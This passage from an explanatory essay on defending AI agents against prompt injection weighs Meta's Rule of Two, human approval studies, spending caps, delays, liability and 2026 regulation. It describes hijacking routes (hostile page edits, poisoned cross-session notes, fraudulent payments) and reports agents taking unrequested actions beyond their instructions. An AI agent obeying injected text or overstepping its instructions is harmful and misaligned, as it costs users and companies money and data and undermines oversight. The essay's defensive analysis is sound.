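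In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) called Meta's rule the best practical advice available. He soon added an objection, which he also posted on Hacker News. Meta's diagram marks A and C together as safe, but an agent can do harm without any private data. For example, an agent that tidies a public encyclopedia reads text from strangers (A) and can delete pages (C), so a hostile edit could make it delete thousands. Meta could reply that the right to delete pages counts as access to a sensitive system, so the agent has all three properties. But then the rule works only if somebody has already recognised which systems are sensitive.

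The rule also applies to one session at a time. An agent might read a hostile page in one session and save a note about it, then read the note in a later session when it has access to private data and email. Each session appears to satisfy the rule unless the software records that the note came from an untrusted source. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) describes a version of the rule that labels each tool with colours, and warns that trusted inputs can later be compromised.

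Perhaps the biggest weakness is that the Rule of Two ignores the size of the loss. The shopping agent and the company's agent both have all three properties, so the rule requires supervision for both, even though their expected losses per user differ by a factor of two million. The rule is a good way to find agents that need attention, but it doesn't measure how much protection each one needs.

### What people approve

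Both agents could ask a person for approval before paying. But in Anthropic's experiment with coding agents, paid testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If the company's staff did no better with payments, approval would reduce the expected loss from $400,000 to about $346,000. To reduce it to $1,000, the staff would have to catch 99.75% of the fraudulent payments.

People without a software background also approve many actions they shouldn't. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 such people supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

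One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only on actions that an automatic reviewer passed to them. The third group first wrote their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. The table shows how often each group approved some of the unrequested actions when the software asked.

| Unrequested action | Asked about everything | Asked by automatic reviewer | Asked under own rules |
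|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Call the airport about the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

Participants who wrote rules in advance blocked 40% of the unrequested actions overall, compared with 60% for people who were asked about everything, yet they still reported feeling in control. Writing rules in advance lets people decide calmly what an agent must never do, but these participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision.

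It isn't clear why they approved more. The last column leaves out people who had chosen "never", who may have been the most cautious. Yan also assigned some later recruits only to this group. The participants faced no attacker and had no real money or messages at stake, and calling an airport would do little harm.

In the second group, the automatic reviewer flagged all seven unrequested actions, and people then approved nearly half of them. If the software had blocked everything the reviewer flagged, it would have stopped all seven, but also three of the 11 actions the user needed.

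*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which reports on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that how closely people watch an agent depends partly on time and fatigue. They also care about being able to undo an action and work out afterwards what happened, and a yes-or-no prompt doesn't let them do either.

A careful person can still do better than software. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier account of the feature, reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. In these misses, the classifier had usually identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic conceded that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action. Few people do that for long, so approval is best saved for a small number of important decisions.

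### Caps, delays and a second channel

Other remedies reduce the loss from a successful attack without relying on the model to resist it or a person to stay alert. Suppose the company's payment system sends no more than $10,000 a week to accounts it has never paid before. The agent is still just as easy to fool, but the limit cuts the loss per successful attack from $2 million to about $10,000, and the expected yearly loss from $400,000 to $2,000.

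The cap has to limit the total paid over a period as well as each payment, or a hijacked agent can make the same payment fifty times. It also has to treat a known supplier's new bank details as a new account, and the agent must have no way to change the cap. Willison similarly recommends that coding agents use only credentials with strict spending limits and no connection to live systems.

The company could also hold payments to new accounts for a day. If staff notice half of the fraudulent ones in that time, the expected loss falls to $1,000. British banks have been able to hold suspicious payments for up to 72 extra hours since October 2024. Deleted files can go into a recycling bin that the agent can't empty. But a delay doesn't help once confidential documents have leaked, and it stops a fraudulent payment only if someone notices in time. Notice of a held payment has to reach a person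 by a route the agent doesn't control, because a hijacked email agent could delete it.

Confirmation through a separate channel is stronger. Before the first payment to a new account, an employee phones the supplier on a number already on file. If the call catches nine in ten of the remaining fraudulent payments, the expected loss falls to $100 a year. The employee should see the amount and account number as the payment system recorded them, not the agent's description, because an agent that has been misled by a false claim may repeat it in its request for approval.

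These figures optimistically assume that each check works independently of the others, but the checks would have to fail badly to bring the loss back to $400,000. They also interrupt staff only when the company pays someone new, so staff have less reason to start clicking "yes" automatically.

### Who pays, and who would insure it

If shoppers lose $2 million a year to hijacked agents, the total may be acceptable even though the way the losses are distributed is not. Syed and colleagues say one way agents can fail is by causing harm for which no liable party can be identified. The developer trained the model, another company may have built the agent, the user chose its permissions, and a criminal, who is usually the hardest of them to find, wrote the attack.

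Existing American rules fit this badly. A consumer who promptly reports an unauthorised bank transfer is usually liable for no more than $50. But a transfer generally counts as authorised if the customer had given account access to the person who made it, and it isn't clear how this applies to an agent hijacked by a hostile page. Businesses have less protection. If a bank follows a reasonable security procedure that it agreed with the customer, it can normally treat the payment order as genuine, so the company with the hijacked agent would probably bear the loss.

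The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive will apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, and the developer of a defective product is still liable even if a third party, such as a hacker, contributed to the damage. But the directive covers injury, damaged property and destroyed personal data, not purely financial loss. A person whose private emails were deleted might have a claim under it, while one whose agent paid a fraudster would have to rely on other laws.

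How liability is divided affects security as well as fairness. Only the developer can make the model harder to fool, and only the user can limit how much money the agent controls. If either one bears every loss, the other has less reason to reduce the risk. With card payments, banks and shops bear most of the responsibility for fraud and can spread the cost over millions of customers.

Insurance can spread losses too, but it doesn't reduce them. An insurer would have to charge the company without payment controls more than $400,000 a year, so it would probably insist on controls first. Correlated losses are harder to insure, because an insurer that covers 10,000 companies using the same agent could face all their claims in the same week. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large insurers had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from business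 policies.

### What governments and standards bodies did in 2026

The US government spent the year gathering views and writing voluntary guidance. In January the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, asked for advice on securing agents and said the responses might inform technical guidelines (Federal Register, 2026). CAISI had already run experiments on agent hijacking, from which NIST concluded that evaluations need to be adaptive.

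NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production*). According to ExecutiveGov, the initiative's priorities are industry-led standards, open protocols for agents, and research on agent security and identity. The law firm Pillsbury expects such work could eventually influence what companies demand from suppliers and what regulators expect of banks. Voluntary standards can therefore matter, but usually only after some years.

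Two documents followed in the autumn. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued a NIST series on how agents identify themselves and obtain authorisation. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) set out a draft taxonomy of attacks and mitigations, intended as a common vocabulary for later standards and practice guides.

The most practical American guidance largely leaves out prompt injection. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices, including monitoring for unexpected activity, preserving evidence and shutting agents down. It is mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents, and it covers "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take. The definition excludes actions directed by an adversary, such as those an agent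 takes when it obeys a hostile email. The same monitoring and shutdown procedures would still help against prompt injection, but a company could follow the guidance without recording any injections.

CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is in some difficulty. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. This matters because many of the published success rates come from the companies that sell the agents.

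The EU's AI Act goes further, but only for certain uses. High-risk systems must resist attempts by outsiders to alter their behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities, which describes prompt injection. The people overseeing them must also be able to stay aware of automation bias. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed postponing many of them to as late as December 2027. The high-risk list includes tools for hiring and credit scoring but not agents that shop or pay invoices, so the requirements would not normally cover either agent in the loss calculation.

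In December 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised relying on limits outside the model. This is still the clearest official statement on the subject and is close to what the loss calculation implies, but companies don't have to follow it.

### When to hand over authority

People who accept that there may be no general solution still disagree about when to give agents high-stakes autonomy. The most cautious would wait for a guarantee. Their best argument is that testing can't justify deploying agents without one when the possible loss is large, since no realistic test could show a failure rate as low as one in 400,000 against attackers who adapt. Willison says that in application security "99% is a failing grade", because an attacker will find the remaining 1%. The Decoder considers agents hard to justify for banking or confidential documents until developers fix the underlying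 flaw.

Waiting for a general solution has drawbacks too. Human employees also pay false invoices, so keeping agents out doesn't eliminate the risk. Some customers will give their passwords to unapproved agents if their bank offers nothing better. A guarantee covers only the harms its designer listed, so even those who wait for one would have to decide which harms are acceptable.

A middle course is to release agents task by task, wherever a design can limit the damage. A company could let an agent reorder stock this year and pay existing suppliers the next, without waiting for anyone to secure a general assistant. It wouldn't need an accurate estimate of how often attacks succeed, because the limits would hold even if every attack fooled the model. Syed and colleagues similarly want safeguards to match the harm a failure could do, and warn against using safeguards meant for low-risk uses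 in high-risk ones.

This is slow and expensive, though. Red Hat notes that developers have to custom-build designs that separate reading from acting for each application, and that removing context can make the agents less successful. The limits on an agent may also loosen over time. An agent confined to existing suppliers is more useful if it can add new ones, and a manager who remembers no problems with the last small extension may find the next one reasonable.

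The third approach is to release agents broadly and manage the losses, much as banks manage card fraud. OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection with scams fits this approach. Supporters can argue that agents should be compared with what people do now. Testers approved most of the dangerous commands in a set, while Anthropic's classifier stopped 89% of the same set. Developers would also learn about real attacks from small losses, which they can't do if nobody uses the agents.

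Willison points to the 11% it missed, and even Anthropic makes an exception for high-stakes changes to production systems. Card fraud is manageable because each loss is small, banks can often reverse it, someone has agreed to pay for it, and one stolen card doesn't expose all the others. A shopping agent can meet those conditions if its provider limits individual and total spending. An agent with free access to company funds meets none of them, so managing losses is the wrong approach unless the company first adds caps, delays and separate confirmations.
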